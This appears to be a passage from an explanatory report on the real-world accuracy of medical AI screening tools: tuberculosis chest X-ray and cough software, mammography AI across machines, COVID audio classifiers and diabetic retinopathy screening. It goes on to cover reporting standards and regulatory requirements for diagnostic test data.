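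To estimate accuracy, the team had to assume how many of the untested people had tuberculosis. When they assumed 0.1%, based on a Ugandan study that had tested everyone, the software had a sensitivity of 79.1% at the manufacturer's threshold and an AUC of 0.92. When they assumed 0.3%, the national prevalence, sensitivity fell to 65.6% and the AUC to 0.83. A difference of two cases per thousand untested people changed sensitivity by more than 13 points, so the 79.1% estimate is reliable only if the 0.1% assumption is accurate. Specificity was 94.8% in both cases, so the team's conclusion that specificity is higher than earlier studies had found holds under either assumption.

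People who were tested can also be wrongly labelled negative. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, a review, reports that a mobile programme in Nigeria found 11 more cases by following up people who had very high X-ray scores but had tested negative on a single sputum sample. Without the follow-up, each case would have counted as a false alarm by the software.

### The same software on another machine

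Kelly and colleagues also ran the mammography software on 9,266 new women at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its results influence care. They had set its threshold with data from about 2016, and a shift was clear within two weeks. The software flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first radiologist. After they raised the threshold, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

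The episode is a direct test of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With the first two recall rates and the 91.3% sensitivity and 94.1% specificity from the older images, the formula gives a breast cancer prevalence of 6.3% among the women at one service and 7.5% at the other. Radiologists found cancer in 0.7% and 0.8%. The estimates were about nine times too high because the specificity measured on the older images did not hold at these services. Without the radiologists' results, a team could have mistaken this error for an unusually high rate of breast cancer. No comparable check exists for Dytective's public users.

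Although the threshold had failed, the software could still tell breasts with cancer from those without, at least when radiologists also found the cancer. Its AUC for single breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, based on cancers found within three months. Three months is too short to reveal interval cancers, and with only 73 cancers the test could not have detected a modest decline in AUC. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the threshold failed because of newer X-ray machines, radiologists who had become more specific, and a different mix of cases. In the older data, the software's recall rate had already been 10.9% on a newer X-ray machine from one manufacturer and 6.3% on its predecessor.

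A new threshold is not always enough. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in a Swiss canton, where the cancer registry supplied the cancers that appeared within a year. With one threshold for all machines, the results were:

| Machine | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
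|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 83.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% | 94.3% |

The program gave much lower scores to images from the Philips machine. A lower threshold for that machine raised sensitivity to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three machines, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the program. According to an executive of the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Each site used one machine at a time, but differences between the women at different sites are unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips images. The sensitivities are imprecise (there were only 35 cancers on the Philips machine), but the shift in scores is clear across thousands of images.

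The strongest way to isolate the effect of a recording device is to record the same person on several devices at once. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses three tuberculosis datasets, one of which was recorded this way in Zambia with three phones and an audio recorder. Classifiers trained on one device generally did worse on the others, although the people, their illness and their labels were the same. Classifiers trained on one phone and tested on the recorder had an AUC of 0.675, 0.655 or 0.725, depending on the phone. Training on all three phones gave 0.732, a small gain over the best phone, but the result held with the same number of training samples.

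Accuracy fell more between datasets. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on the Zambian data and 0.58 on CODA, a collection from several countries. Within CODA, a close copy of the winning entry to a public competition gave people without tuberculosis a higher average risk in countries where the disease was more common. Prevalence explained 95% of the variation between countries in these averages. The classifier seems to have detected where a recording was made, which would raise its measured accuracy in ordinary cross-validation.

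Zhang and colleagues attribute the cough models' drop in performance on other datasets more to recording conditions than to differences between populations, partly because the performance of a simple model based on age, sex, symptoms and medical history dropped less. Trained in Zambia, the simple model had an AUC of 0.75 there and about 0.65 on each of the other datasets. Because this model uses no recordings, its loss of 0.1 suggests that the populations differ too.

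### Who turns up for the test

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported that software could detect the infection from a cough or a voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 such papers, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. For their own study, they collected recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Everyone had taken a laboratory (PCR) test, so unverified negatives were not a problem. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 when they split the participants at random.

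The weakness lay in recruitment. Most of those who came through the national testing service had been tested because they reported symptoms, so in the study infection and symptoms went together far more closely than in the population. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a random sample with 2% infected. A classifier could score well by hearing that somebody was ill. To remove this shortcut, the team built a test set in which infected and uninfected people had the same ages, genders and symptoms:

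| Test set | AUC from the recording | AUC from a symptom questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the participants | 0.846 | |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.757 |
| Matched on age, gender and symptoms | 0.619 | |

The matched result is the right one for judging whether COVID-19 has a sound of its own. It underestimates accuracy in real use, because infected people do have more symptoms than uninfected people, and a screening test may use that difference. The middle row is closer to practice. There the team set the share of people with symptoms at 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected, and a few questions about symptoms and background predicted infection slightly better than the recording did. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.787. This was a simulation from existing recordings, not a trial in use, but the questionnaire also did better than the recording on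 a dataset that another team had collected (0.81 against 0.68).

Spectrum effects also appear with software that detects the disease itself. CAD4TB, another program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, had an AUC of 0.87 among 1,392 people who came to health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa with symptoms, according to *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*. At the threshold that caught 90% of cases, its specificity was 68.2%. In five South African studies that looked for cases in the community, the same version had an AUC of 0.85 among people with symptoms and 0.79 among those without. Specificity at 90% sensitivity was 44.9%, so more than half of the people without tuberculosis would have needed a further test. Both sets of figures rest on laboratory tests of sputum, so label error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Schools make a similar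 change in population when they use a dyslexia test developed on diagnosed children to screen undiagnosed ones.

### A case where accuracy held

Google's software for diabetic retinopathy has screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled these screenings about every three months from 2019 to 2023 and had three ophthalmologists grade each photograph. The sample covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Because it was random, it included people the software had cleared, so the grading could reveal missed cases.

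For severe or proliferative disease, the software was 97.0% sensitive and 96.4% specific. For the broader group of sight-threatening disease, it was 95.9% sensitive and 94.9% specific, similar to or better than the 91.4% and 95.4% from an earlier prospective study in Thailand. Precision for severe disease was only 50.7%, but this is expected with that sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 3.7% and does not indicate a fault. The software graded four severe cases too low, but it called them moderate, so they were still referred. No severe case missed a referral, though with 146 severe cases in the sample, a true rate of missed referrals as high as 2.5% would still be compatible with that result.

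Two exclusions probably raised the measured accuracy. The figures leave out photographs that were too poor to grade, 13% of the sample by the ophthalmologists' count and 21% by the software's. The software refers these patients anyway, which keeps them safe but adds to the clinics' work. The team also kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removed some of the hardest cases. The graders, like the software, could find only disease visible in a photograph. None of this is likely to turn 97% into a poor result. Brant and colleagues call such monitoring costly but recommend that other companies do it too and publish what they find.

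The finding does not extend to other products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several programs in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%.

### What reporting standards and regulators require

STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, was first published in 2003. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) adapts it for AI. It builds on the 2015 edition, under which authors should explain why they chose their reference standard, how they handled people who never got it, how severe the cases were, and what treatment people received between the test and the reference standard. Authors should also state the test's intended use, which would reveal a mismatch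 if a test meant for undiagnosed children was studied in diagnosed ones. STARD-AI governs only what a paper discloses, so a study with 3,252 unexamined controls can comply by describing them clearly.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) nonbinding 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests recommends using "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the condition. A manufacturer that compares its test with anything else should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Mermel urges the same restraint for labels based on subjective readings. The guidance also advises against re-testing only the people on whom two tests disagree. Where examining everyone is impractical, it allows a manufacturer to apply the reference standard to a suitable subset, such as a random sample, and adjust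 the estimates accordingly. For Dytective's controls, that would mean the sample of examinations described in the previous section.

Of the three, only the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets a legal requirement for the data. Article 10 requires the datasets used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps and biases in the data and have suitable procedures for labelling. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under the 2024 text, the rules apply to these devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest.

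Article 10 does not define a label error, set a tolerable error rate, or require developers to examine people recorded as healthy. A developer could argue that examining thousands of controls goes beyond "the best extent possible", but that argument would be harder to make about a sample of 300.
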